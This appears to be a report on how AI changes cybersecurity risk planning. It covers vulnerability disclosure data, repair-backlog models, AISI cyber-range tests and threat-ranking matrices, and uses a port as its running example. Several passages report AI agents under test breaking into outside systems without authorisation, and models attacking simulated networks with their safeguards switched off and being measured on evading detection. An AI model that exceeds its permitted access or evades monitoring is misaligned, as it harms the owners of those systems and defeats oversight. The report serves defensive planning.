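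Access more than doubled disclosures (the actual estimate was 0.784 on a logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 2.2), adding about 36 a month for a firm that had averaged 29. High-impact flaws rose about two and a half times. Memory errors are the easiest for AI to find because a crash confirms them, but missing permission checks and other flaws that no automatic test can confirm rose about as much. Fuzzers tend to miss these flaws. Flaws credited to the firms' own security teams rose from about 4 a month per firm to 32.

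Chinese firms are an imperfect comparison because most are smaller and follow different disclosure rules. Compared with 26 large firms from other countries, the estimated increase was only about 40%, with weaker statistical evidence. Mosk had to end that comparison in May because Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations in June, including some in power, water, healthcare and communications (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). The short window may account for much of the difference, since the effect relative to Chinese firms was also small at first, at roughly 27% in the first month of access and 68% in the second.

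Outside researchers who earn part of their income from rewards for reporting flaws had no access to Mythos. After the launch, those who had previously worked only on Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws in that code and about two and a half times as many in code from other non-Chinese suppliers. Part of the fall may reflect a trend that began before the launch. If researchers really have moved to other suppliers' code, a port whose cargo software comes from a supplier outside the programme could benefit from having more people search it for flaws, as long as they report what they find.

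Mosk found no sign that repair slowed. The Zero Day Initiative, which passes outsiders' discoveries to suppliers, records when it reported each flaw and when the fix came out. Using these records, Mosk ruled out a slowdown of more than about 13% at the Glasswing firms. But the data cover only flaws that suppliers fixed and published. The 13 firms published roughly 470 extra flaws a month, while Anthropic's partners found over 10,000 serious ones in their first month. A long queue of flaws awaiting repair could have built up without appearing in Mosk's figures.

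The results on attacks need the most careful reading, because the share of published flaws that attackers exploit can fall when firms publish more flaws, even if they prevent no attacks. Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the Glasswing firms' published flaws within a month. That share fell by 0.9 percentage points, or about two thirds, relative to Chinese firms. But the number of exploited flaws did not change relative to the other large firms. The Glasswing firms kept publishing about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months. That is 1.7% of about 380 published flaws, but it would be only 1.0% if publications rose by two thirds, to about 630.

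Mosk calls this dilution and treats the fall in the share as suggestive. The fall is still mildly good news, because the additional flaws did not bring a matching rise in attacks. Any preventive effect would take longer to show, since before the launch attackers had already prepared most of the zero-days they used in those months. With so few exploited flaws, the data can rule out a doubling of attacks but not a moderate rise or fall.

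Mosk also could not see when users installed the patches. This matters for the port because its crane maker might release a fix within a week, but the terminal company would have to stop a crane to install it, and could reasonably wait for the next scheduled maintenance.

### When repair falls behind

Large software firms have paid security staff, so they may keep up with a volume of findings that overwhelms volunteers or a port's three-person IT team. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (Faghani, 2026) treats the problem as a queue that flaws enter when discovered and leave when repaired.

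The queue draws on a pool of undiscovered flaws, which changes over time:

change in pool = new flaws − flaws discovered − flaws removed in other ways

Software updates, added equipment and changed settings introduce new flaws. Some old flaws disappear undiscovered, for instance when an operator scraps the program that contains them. Because new flaws keep appearing, searchers do not simply use up the supply, as they would in the fixed-stock models Rescorla tested.

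Not every discovery needs work. Some are false, and others cannot do harm where they are. The number that joins the repair queue each month is

a = θ × k × λ × U

where U is the number of flaws in the pool, λ is the share that searchers would find in a month without AI, k is the factor by which AI speeds up discovery, and θ is the share of discoveries that need repair. If a team can repair μ flaws a month, the backlog stays under control as long as a is less than μ. The largest speed-up that the team can absorb is therefore μ / (θλU).

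Suppose the port's systems contain 200 undiscovered flaws. Ten new ones arrive each month and searchers find 5%, also ten, so the pool stays level. Half of the discoveries need repair, which makes five a month, and the team can handle eight. It can absorb a speed-up of 8 / 5 = 1.6. Now AI makes discovery four times as fast:

| Month | Undiscovered at the start | Found | Needing repair | Backlog at the end |
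| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 200 | 40 | 20 | 12 |
| 3 | 146 | 29 | 15 | 28 |
| 8 | 81 | 16 | 8 | 38 |
| 12 | 63 | 13 | 6 | 34 |
| 24 | 51 | 10 | 5 | 3 |

The backlog peaks in the eighth month and clears early in the third year. By then the pool has shrunk to about 50, a quarter of what it was. So the port ends up safer, but only after two years with known, unrepaired flaws.

In the long run, the repair workload depends only on how fast new flaws arrive, not on the speed-up k, because at any search speed the pool stops shrinking once discoveries equal new flaws. If 20 new flaws arrived each month, ten would need repair against a capacity of eight, and the backlog would grow without limit even if nobody used AI. Faghani distinguishes the temporary shock of draining an old pool from the permanent load of continual changes to the software. A planner can meet the temporary shock by hiring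 contractors for two years, but the permanent load requires changing less software, buying better software or permanently enlarging the team.

Overload also makes a backlog more dangerous than its size suggests, because a team swamped with reports sorts them badly and fixes some trivial flaws before serious ones. AI may also shorten the time an attacker needs to write an exploit. If a repair takes 30 days and an exploit takes 20, the system is exposed for 10 days. If AI halves the attacker's time to 10 days, the exposure doubles to 20.

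Faghani then asks whether a break-in at one system will spread. Each connection between two systems has a strength, which falls if the owner puts a barrier on it and rises with the backlog at the receiving end. The model combines all the connections into one number, the spectral radius ρ. If every system connects to the same number of others with equal strength, ρ is that number times the strength. An outbreak starting from a few compromised systems dies out if

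κ × ρ < δ

where κ scales the overall speed of spread and δ is the rate at which defenders contain compromised systems. With κ set to 1, suppose each of the port's computers connects to four others with a basic strength of 0.25, and defenders take two days on average to contain a compromised one, so δ is 0.5 a day. Faghani multiplies the strength by 1 − e^(−0.55B), where B is the backlog on the receiving computer.

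| Situation | Calculation of ρ | ρ | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One unrepaired flaw per computer | 4 × 0.25 × 0.42 | 0.42 | Dies out |
| Four unrepaired flaws per computer | 4 × 0.25 × 0.89 | 0.89 | Spreads |
| Four flaws, with connections weakened by 60% | 4 × 0.25 × 0.89 × 0.4 | 0.36 | Dies out |

As the backlog grows, a local break-in can therefore become a cascade with no change in the network. Barriers can stop the cascade even if nothing is repaired. The condition applies to a backlog that stays fixed during the outbreak, which is a reasonable assumption for an attack that lasts days and a backlog that builds up over months.

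Faghani's simulations are harder to use. They cover 260 imaginary systems with discovery running at up to ten times its normal speed. In a network where many systems depend on a few hubs, with discovery at eight times normal speed, Faghani compared doubled repair capacity with barriers that weaken connections by 60%. In the results table, the measure of risk was 0.657 with doubled repair, 0.828 with barriers and 0.623 with both. Doubled repair also reduced the size of the cascade from 0.838 to 0.587, while barriers reduced it only to 0.790. One likely reason is that at such speeds attackers enter many systems directly through their own unrepaired flaws, which barriers between systems don't prevent. The abstract, however, states that in such networks barriers can do more against spreading compromise than faster repair alone.

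Faghani did not fit the parameters to any real organisation and presents the simulations as a check on how the model behaves. A port therefore cannot learn from them whether to buy barriers or hire repair staff. It could get closer to an answer by measuring three inputs to the model: how many valid findings arrive each month, how many its team closes, and how many other computers an intruder can reach from each computer.

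### AI attacks on simulated networks

A model that finds flaws for defenders can find them for attackers too, but an attacker also has to move through a network once inside. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can do this on cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks. AISI gives the model a goal, and the model has to work out how to reach it.

| Test | Model | Full completions |
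| --- | --- | --- |
| The Last Ones, April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 attempts |
| Cooling Tower, April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | None |
| The Last Ones, May 2026 | Newer version of Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 attempts |
| Cooling Tower, May 2026 | Newer version of Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 attempts |
| Zero Energy, December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy, December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 finished runs |
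| Zero Energy, December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 runs |

The Last Ones is a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from scouting to full control, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes the network as small and weakly defended. It had no defensive software or active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would have set off alarms.

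Cooling Tower includes operational technology, so it is closer to a port's cranes or a power station. Mythos failed it in April, in the ordinary office part of the network, before reaching the industrial controls. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reported the successes a month later. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that AISI estimated in November 2025 that cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, shortened this to 4.7 months in February 2026, and then found that Mythos and GPT-5.5 far exceeded that estimate.

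Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building the Zero Energy cyber range and expected that no model released in 2026 would beat it. The designers tried to build a secure network and left no deliberate way in, whereas they had planted a route for the attacker to find in earlier ranges. The models had to take control of the research department's Windows computers. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes how they formed hypotheses about the defences, ran experiments and built their own tools. GPT-6.2 Astra needed a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per run, while GPT-6 Astra needed 42.6 hours and $429.

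Some conditions made the attack easier. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, and the network ran without one important Windows protection because it did not work well in the simulation. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a set-up error also let the models reach internal services without first breaking in from outside, though they still had no passwords. AISI plans to test starting from outside and from inside the network separately in the next version. But AISI also limited the models by disconnecting them from the internet, and it thinks a larger budget or a human guide could have improved their results.

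Zero Energy had automated protection on its computers, but no person or AI watched the network for intruders or responded to them. A separate test by the security firm Irregular suggests that this matters. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 100% on isolated network-attack tasks but 52% on evading detection, almost the same as the older GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. Astra did not succeed against fully hardened targets. Attack skill had improved faster than stealth, at least in that model, so monitoring by people who can act on an alarm may now be more valuable relative to hardening than it was a year earlier.

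The price also undermines likelihood ratings based on how much skill an attack needs. At $168 a run, an attacker with access to such a model and $10,000 could try 59 networks like this one. The remaining obstacles are getting a capable model without its safeguards, gaining a first foothold and avoiding the defenders. Planners would do better to estimate how hard these are to overcome than to rely on the cost of expertise.

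### Attacks in autumn 2026

Officials also reported more real attacks. On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) described a marked rise since September in attacks using AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own. CyberScoop reported in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) that attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to commercial ones. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October (about 52 a day), against fewer than 200 a month in the spring (fewer than seven a day), according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). Many of these breaches are thought to involve AI, but the count does not show how many.

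The FBI warned on 5 December that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure worldwide since at least October (Newsweek, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks*, 2026). Engadget mentions an AI-powered hack that disabled some of the UK benefits department's online services for days. Anthropic and OpenAI have both disclosed that AI agents under test broke into outside systems without any malicious user involved.

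This does not mean that most attackers now rely on newly discovered flaws. The NCSC judged that the attacks it had seen were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not novel, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only 2 of the 442 published vulnerabilities whose discovery it could credit to Anthropic. Some of those flaws had been public for only a few months, so the number may rise.

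In Mosk's data, the first evidence of an attack on exploited flaws in Chinese firms' products, many of them in routers and cameras, came a median of 175 days after publication. An owner who had installed an available patch within five months would have been safe from many of these attacks. Among exploited flaws in products from the Glasswing firms, the largest suppliers, 57% were already under attack when the firm published them, so prompt patching could not have prevented the first attacks. Both figures count each flaw once, although one old flaw can account for thousands of break-ins.

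For most organisations, then, AI has so far raised the risk from neglected maintenance sooner than the risk from unknown flaws. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, cautioned that the Zero Energy test did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But the agency now advises treating any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as out of date, according to Engadget.

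Haigh advises organisations to deal with vulnerabilities in connected systems within hours rather than days, watch continuously for intruders, and disconnect old equipment that nobody can patch or monitor, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. The port could do most of this for its office computers and cargo software. Its crane controls are harder to protect because the terminal company can neither patch them within hours nor do without them. It could disconnect them from the internet, but it would then have to call in a technician for work the crane maker now does remotely.

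## Threat matrices that rank attackers by capability

Groups form, split and learn, so planners cannot list every attacker, just as they cannot list every vulnerability. They can instead prepare for the classes of attacker in a threat matrix, which has a row for each class and a column for each attribute, such as skill or patience.

Sandia National Laboratories published its Generic Threat Matrix in 2007. Duggan and colleagues thought that defenders were wasting effort on whichever group was in the news, and that they made assumptions about groups whose names they knew well. The matrix left out names, motives and goals and scored attackers only on commitment and resources.

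### Sandia's eight levels

| Level | Intensity | Stealth | Time | Technical personnel | Cyber knowledge | Kinetic knowledge | Access |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | High | High | Years to decades | Hundreds | High | High | High |
| 2 | High | High | Years to decades | Tens of tens | Medium | High | Medium |
| 3 | High | High | Months to years | Tens of tens | High | Medium | Medium |
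| 4 | Medium | High | Weeks to months | Tens | High | Medium | Medium |
| 5 | High | Medium | Weeks to months | Tens | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| 6 | Medium | Medium | Weeks to months | Ones | Medium | Medium | Low |
| 7 | Medium | Medium | Months to years | Tens | Low | Low | Low |
| 8 | Low | Low | Days to weeks | Ones | Low | Low | Low |

Level 1 is the most capable. The attributes have these meanings:

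- Intensity is how much the attackers will risk. At the high level they accept deaths, including their own. At the medium level they accept prison but usually not deaths, and at the low level they accept neither.
- Stealth is how well they can hide their plans, structure and operations.
- Time is how long they can spend preparing an attack.
- Technical personnel is the number of members who build and use the group's weapons. "Tens of tens" means several small teams with limited contact between them.
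- Cyber knowledge is skill with computers and networks, and kinetic knowledge is skill with physical systems. A high score requires expert skill and the ability to run training and research programmes.
- Access is the ability to get a member inside a restricted system, for example by planting an employee, blackmailing one or breaking into a poorly protected network.

These scores allow 3⁵ × 4² = 3,888 combinations, but the matrix has only eight rows, so most groups will not fit any row exactly. Analysts choose the most similar row. Duggan and colleagues made neighbouring rows differ in at least three attributes to prevent ties, but ties can still happen. For example, two novices who spend a month planning an attack, with medium intensity, medium stealth and low access, match level 6 in five attributes and level 7 in five.

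The table leaves out money, equipment and technology. Duggan and colleagues call these multipliers, which can strengthen an attribute but never change a group's level. An earlier table in *Generic Threat Profiles* (Duggan, 2005) had six categories and scored funding as an attribute. The later version dropped funding because the buying power of money changes and is hard to translate into capability.

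### Warning a utility without naming the attacker

The matrix also lets intelligence agencies warn companies that are not allowed to see classified files. An analyst with access to the files decides which level a group belongs to and tells a power company, for example, only that level. The company's staff then look for routes into their systems that a group at that level could use, and choose defences for those routes.

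If the hypothetical port received a warning about a level 4 group, it would learn that a small team with expert computer skills might prepare for weeks or months and could get someone limited access. It might then check its temporary staff as well as its network. But it would not learn what the group wanted, and a gang that steals cargo could be in the same row as one that sabotages cranes, although the port would defend against them differently.

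In *Cyber Threat Metrics* (2012), Mateski, Trevino and colleagues reused the matrix unchanged for assessments of US civilian agencies. They wanted different analysts to describe the same threat in the same way, and disliked labels such as "hacker" and "nation state" because these encourage guesses about motives and resources.

### Problems with the matrix

Duggan and colleagues offered two kinds of validation. The first used attack trees, diagrams that break an attack into the steps an attacker must complete. Another Sandia team was already using the matrix in attack trees for cargo shipments to match each step with the capability it required. Duggan and colleagues concluded from this work that the seven attributes covered everything relevant and did not overlap, but they published no measurements to support this.

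They also tried the matrix on past attacks, using news reports:

- In 2007 attackers flooded Estonian government, bank and newspaper websites with traffic for at least two months. Duggan and colleagues judged this consistent with levels 1 to 3 if a single organisation was responsible. They acknowledged that separate groups would need separate ratings.
- Joseph Konopka, who called himself Dr. Chaos, led a group that vandalised power substations and communications equipment in the United States and caused $2.5 million to $3 million of damage. They placed him at level 6.
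- Vandals shot at transmission towers in Oregon and felled trees onto power lines in West Virginia. They matched levels 7 and 8.

In each case, the researchers started with a known attack and found rows that fit it. They did not check whether two analysts working separately would choose the same row, or whether a row could help predict an attack.

The order of the rows is also not always clear. Duggan and colleagues say that lower-numbered levels are generally more dangerous, but some levels exceed the one ranked above them on particular attributes, and they give no weights for trading one attribute against another. Level 3 has more cyber knowledge than level 2, so a port concerned only about its cargo software might have more to fear from level 3. Level 5 has more intensity than level 4, and level 7 has more people and time than level 6.

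Their claim that the attributes are independent is harder to defend. They write that there are "no inherent dependencies between any two threat attributes", and then list several:

- More technical personnel necessarily bring greater intensity, knowledge and access.
- A group in the smallest size class, one to several people, cannot have high knowledge, because it has little capacity for research or for sharing information. Nor can it have high intensity, because its members are unlikely to sacrifice themselves.
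- A group with high knowledge of one kind cannot have low knowledge of the other.
- A group with high knowledge of either kind has at least medium access.

Level 7 contradicts the first of these, since it has more personnel than level 6 but less knowledge, and no more intensity or access. The inconsistency matters because an analyst needs evidence for every score if the attributes are independent, but can infer missing scores from known ones if they are linked. Those inferences will be wrong when something breaks the links, and AI can break several of them at once.

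### Other ways to rank attackers

The Defense Science Board's *Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat* (2013), written for the US Department of Defense, ranks attackers by their relation to vulnerabilities, using six tiers grouped into three pairs.

| Tiers | What the attackers can do | Recommended response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| I and II | Use known flaws, with other people's tools (I) or their own (II) | Defend the systems |
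| III and IV | Find unknown flaws, with larger and better-funded teams at tier IV | Defend, and prepare to limit the consequences |
| V and VI | Create flaws, for instance by tampering with products before delivery; tier VI adds spies and other military and intelligence methods, on a large scale | Deter the states responsible |

A Soviet operation shows why creating flaws belongs in its own class. Sixteen typewriters modified by Soviet agents reached US diplomatic buildings in Moscow and Leningrad between 1976 and 1984, where they transmitted nearly every keystroke to a listening post. The Americans learned of this only through a tip from another country's intelligence service. Even then, about 25 engineers had to work six days a week, using X-rays, to find the modification.

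The Defense Science Board cautions against judging an attacker's capability by a single attack. Capable states use the simplest method that will work, partly to hide their better ones, and they may lend tools to less capable groups. Simple methods can also be enough, since the Defense Department's own test teams invariably broke into its networks with tier I and II methods.

MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, developed Cyber Prep, which rates an attacker's capability separately from its intent. In *How Do You Assess Your Organization's Cyber Threat Level?*, Bodeau, Fabius-Greene and Graubart score each adversary from 1 to 5 on capability, intent and targeting (how narrowly and persistently it pursues a victim). In their example, an extremist group that wants to disrupt infrastructure scores 3 for capability, 5 for intent and 4 for targeting. Under Cyber Prep, an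 organisation may prepare for the highest of these scores (level 5) or the lowest (level 3), provided it uses the same method for all its adversaries.

Bodeau and colleagues also describe how some organisations expect an adversary with strong intent to eventually acquire the capability to match, while others expect the adversary to carry on as before. As capable AI gets cheaper, the first assumption becomes safer for planning.

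RAND introduced its scale of operational capacity in a 2024 report on protecting model weights, the learned numbers that make up an AI model. The scale's categories describe operations rather than organisations.

| Category | People | Time | Budget | Starting position |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OC1 | One, with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure or access |
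| OC2 | One capable professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal infrastructure for attacks |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major infrastructure for attacks |
| OC4 | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and help from a state |
| OC5 | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades |

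OC3 also includes insiders, who have less money and skill than a crime syndicate but already have access. The most capable states can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but they reserve OC5 operations for a few priorities.

Each OC category includes all the capacities of the ones below it, unlike Sandia's levels. This makes the ranking consistent but assumes that different abilities rise together. RAND asked experts how feasible 38 methods of attack were for each category. Eight were probably out of reach for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5. RAND warned that these scores described current conditions and could change substantially. Models of financial loss, such as *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), also use similar attacker levels.

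The grid in Irregular's *Threat Models* (2024) covers AI uplift, which is how much AI increases an attacker's success, speed, number of attacks or choice of targets. Its rows run from people with no technical skill to nation states. Its columns are three forms of help: greater expertise, greater scale, and tools that somebody else makes with AI. Greater expertise might let a technical amateur carry out a complete attack, or a criminal organisation take on well-defended targets. Greater scale might let the criminal organisation send many more personalised phishing messages. The third column includes people who never use an AI model but obtain an automated attack tool from someone who does. Irregular gives no probabilities, so the grid is better for finding overlooked cases than for ranking them.

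### Three people against the port

Suppose three people want to lock the port's cargo software and demand money. One of them can write simple programs. They will not risk prison, they can spare two weeks, and they discuss their plans carelessly online. None of them has worked at a port or knows anyone there. They match Sandia's level 8 in every attribute.

Now suppose they obtain a model without safeguards that is as capable as the one that broke into AISI's hardest simulated network at a cost of $168 a run.

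| Attribute | Without AI | With AI, under Sandia's rules | With AI, judged by what the group can do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intensity | Low | Low | Low |
| Stealth | Low | Low | Low |
| Time | Days to weeks | Days to weeks | Days to weeks |
| Technical personnel | Ones | Ones | Ones |
| Cyber knowledge | Low | Low | High |
| Kinetic knowledge | Low | Low | Low |
| Access | Low | Low | Medium, through the network only |

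Three of Sandia's rules prevent any change: technology is a multiplier, skill from outside the group does not count as knowledge, and a group this small cannot have high knowledge. The last rule was based on the assumption that research takes many people. AI agents can now do some of that research, and the group can run several at once.

Excluding outside skill made more sense when getting it meant hiring people. Duggan and colleagues noted that buying knowledge could make a group easier to detect. This is still true when a group uses a commercial model, because the provider can monitor and ban its customers, but a group that downloads a model and runs it on its own computers doesn't have to involve anyone else.

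The links between attributes would mislead an analyst in the other direction. Sandia's matrix assumes that an attacker with high cyber knowledge has at least medium kinetic knowledge, and a medium score requires strong practical skill. These three have never worked on a crane. A model can explain how crane controls work, but that is mostly theory.

Even without these rules, the group stays at level 8, because its new profile still matches that row in five attributes and no other row in more than two. A port that received only the level would not learn about the group's new ability to break into networks. Intelligence agencies could avoid this by sending all seven scores. They could also split access into two columns, because Sandia's single score combines breaking in over a network, where AI helps, with getting a person inside. Duggan's 2005 table had a separate column for physical access,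 where the group would still score low.

AI also doesn't change the group's willingness to take risks. None of its three members will walk onto the quay with a false pass, so disconnecting the cranes from the internet would still protect the cranes from this group. A more determined group could bribe a technician. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) describes a RAND workshop on protecting AI companies' research, where experts judged attacks through people to be highly feasible at every level from OC1 to OC5. The port therefore cannot assume that only sophisticated attackers will recruit insiders.

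The time score also stays the same, but with AI, two weeks may be enough for preparation that once took months.

The group's rating does change on the other scales. On the Defense Science Board's scale, the group moves from tier I to tier III if the model finds unknown flaws. Besides defending its systems, the port should then take other steps, such as preparing to run the terminal from paper lists. Under Cyber Prep, the group might score 1 for capability and 2 for both intent and targeting. If AI raises its capability score to 3, its overall level rises from 2 to 3 under the highest-score method and from 1 to 2 under the lowest-score method.

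On RAND's scale the group starts at OC1. The definitions compare an operation with what a given number of people could do, so the group's new category depends on which tools the planner takes those people to have. If they have only the tools of 2024, the group might reach OC3 for breaking into networks. If they also have today's AI, the group stays near OC1, and all five categories become more dangerous. Either reading works if the planner states it and scores the methods of attack accordingly. But moving the group to OC3 also credits three amateurs with the other abilities of a crime syndicate. RAND advises readers to adjust their defences when an attacker differs from its category in this way.

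### What banned accounts show about skill

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Each account received a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the attacker's profile, the model's contribution and the actual or possible harm.

Technical skill was one part of this score, and its correlation with the rest of the score was only 0.28. Differences in skill therefore accounted for roughly 8% of the variation in the other components (0.28 squared is about 0.08). Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that the least skilled attackers used about 16 techniques, or types of attacker behaviour, on average and the most skilled about 20, so the number of techniques was also a weak guide to skill.

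The researchers learned more from the stage of an attack at which attackers used AI. Most used it to prepare, for example by writing malicious software. The 54 accounts that used it to move between computers inside a victim's network had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. Part of this gap may come from the scoring method, because the score also counts potential harm. Guru and colleagues expect AI use at this stage to become a weaker signal as more attackers adopt it. In the second half of the year they already saw more people of low and medium skill using models in live operations.

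The highest-scoring attacker, a state-sponsored espionage group, received 100 points but used only 30 techniques, fewer than some low-risk accounts used. It stood out because its software let the model carry out many stages of an attack in sequence with little human help. None of the seven attributes in Sandia's matrix measures this, but a planner could add a column for it. Duggan and colleagues expected the matrix to need new columns as threats changed.

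These results weaken the case for ranking attackers by personal skill, but they do not show that skill has stopped mattering. The accounts belonged to customers of one company who were caught and left enough evidence to study. Highly skilled attackers may have escaped notice or used other models. The score measures how concerning a case is, and Guru and colleagues say it does not predict whether an attack will succeed. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first half of the year to 56.1% in the second, but better detection may explain part of the rise.

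### Revised scales

RAND has kept its five attacker categories. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprinted the definitions in 2026 and extended the list of attack methods from 38 to 44, mainly to cover the theft of ideas through conversations and documents. The matrix can therefore reflect the effect of AI only through its feasibility scores, which someone has to keep up to date.

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) ranks attackers by their skill with AI. It concerns open-weight models, which anyone can download, and adapts a skill scale from STIX, a standard format for sharing information about cyber threats. The STIX scale runs from people who use tools without understanding them to people who discover and exploit unknown flaws. The adapted scale has five tiers. People at the bottom only type prompts, those in the middle run models on their own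 machines, and those at the top alter the model's weights and develop new capabilities.

This ranking separates people who depend on a company's service from those no company can cut off. It may be less useful for predicting harm, because someone who types prompts into a very capable model could do more damage than an expert who modifies a weak one. Guru and colleagues found no meaningful difference in risk among attackers who used a chat window, a programming interface or a coding agent. But they studied only models that Anthropic hosted, so their result doesn't show whether running a model privately makes an attacker more dangerous.

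The security company Sophos instead classifies attacks by how much of the work AI does. AI may produce a single item such as a fake website, share the work with a person, or run the attack towards a goal that a person has set. Sophos argues that all three let people with intent but few means become credible attackers. A planner could add this classification to any of the older scales, since it describes the attack rather than the attacker's resources and motives.

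### AI agents without a malicious user

In July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. A model that does this may do as much damage as an intruder, even if nobody intended an attack.

An AI agent that enters another company's system while trying to finish a test does not fit easily into Sandia's matrix. The matrix covers only malevolent actors with a political, social or personal goal, and Duggan and colleagues leave equipment failures and natural disasters to safety engineers. The agent has a task, but it need not have a goal of that kind. Several of the matrix's attributes also make little sense for it. Cyber knowledge applies well enough, but willingness to accept prison does not apply to a program, and the number of technical personnel could be counted as one model or a thousand copies.

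Irregular gives the AI model its own row and lists self-improvement and autonomous replication as the dangers to consider. Guru and colleagues add the components of their risk score so that a threat without intent still counts. Traditional risk formulas multiply their factors, so a zero for intent makes the whole result zero. For example, if a beginner accidentally produces a self-spreading exploit, an analyst might score the case 0 out of 10 for intent, 8 for capability and 8 for possible harm. Multiplying these gives 0, while adding them gives 16 out of 30, enough to bring the case to someone's attention.

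The port could avoid the question of malevolence by using NIST's broader definition of a threat, which includes accidents. If the terminal company used an AI agent to schedule crane maintenance, the risk register could then include the agent changing a crane's settings by mistake. The company would have more control over this risk than over an intruder, because it decides which systems its own agent can reach. The port would have to detect and block an agent that escaped from somebody else's test, as it would any other intruder.

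## Matrices of attack techniques and grids of likelihood and impact

To stop a crane, an intruder in the port's office network must find out which computers are there, obtain passwords and cross from the office network to the crane controls. This is true whether the intruder is a gang, a foreign state or a stray AI agent. Catalogues of attack techniques list such steps.

The most widely used catalogue is ATT&CK, which MITRE created in 2013. *MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018) explains that the catalogue grew out of exercises on part of MITRE's own network. One team imitated known attackers and another tried to detect them, on the assumption that the attackers had already got in.

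### How ATT&CK is arranged

ATT&CK is a large table. Each column is a tactic, meaning something the attacker wants to achieve at that point in the attack, and the entries under it are techniques for achieving it. Many techniques have more specific sub-techniques, and examples describe how particular groups have carried them out.

| Tactic | Attacker's aim | One technique in the column | What it might look like at the port |
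| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Initial access | Get in | Exploit Public-Facing Application | Using a flaw in the website where hauliers book collection times |
| Persistence | Stay in | Scheduled Task/Job | Setting a computer to restart the intruder's program every night |
| Credential access | Obtain passwords | OS Credential Dumping | Copying login details stored on a planner's computer |
| Discovery | Learn about the network | System Network Configuration Discovery | Looking up how that computer connects to others |
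| Impact | Disrupt or destroy | Data Destruction | Deleting the container records |

A technique can appear in several columns. For example, intruders use scheduled tasks both to stay in a network and to gain more control over a computer.

When MITRE released ATT&CK to the public in 2015, it covered only Windows networks and had 96 techniques under 9 tactics. The October 2026 release has 227 techniques under 15 tactics for company networks, according to MITRE ATT&CK's *Updates* (2026). A separate table for industrial control systems has 78 techniques under 12 tactics and describes 18 types of equipment that attackers may target. Industries often have different names for the same device, so the table links those names to a common entry, as Industrial Cyber's *MITRE launches ATT&CK v18, expands ICS framework with new Asset objects* reports.

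### Many vulnerabilities, few behaviours

Strom and colleagues catalogued attackers' behaviour because exploits are so numerous that defenders can do little to plan for them beyond scanning for known flaws and patching quickly. General models of an attack's stages, by contrast, are too broad to show which defence would stop which action.

Suppose one attacker enters the port's network through a flaw in the booking website, and another through a flaw in the crane maker's remote maintenance software. Both then need passwords and a route to the controls. An alarm that goes off when someone copies stored passwords could catch either of them, as well as a third attacker who used a zero-day.

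The Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2025), a research centre at MITRE, has linked entries in ATT&CK to vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. For each vulnerability, it records how attackers used it and what they gained. A hospital or port can then see whether its existing defences would limit the damage from a vulnerability it cannot patch yet.

Some common attack techniques need no software flaw, so even a port with perfect software would have to defend against them. Cyentia's *Multi-Source Analysis of Top MITRE ATT&CK Techniques* compared 22 sources of reports on attacks and found that the most frequent technique was logging in with a valid account, such as one whose password the attacker had stolen. Exploiting a public-facing application was the second most common way of getting in.

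AI has not yet made this approach obsolete. NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025, judged that AI would mostly improve existing techniques rather than create new ones, and the agency still described the attacks of autumn 2026 as not novel. But defenders may have less time to notice an intruder. WaterISAC's *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk* describes an attack in which someone with no demonstrated expertise in operational technology used AI to find and pursue a route towards it within hours of entering the office network, before staff who read an alarm the next morning could have responded.

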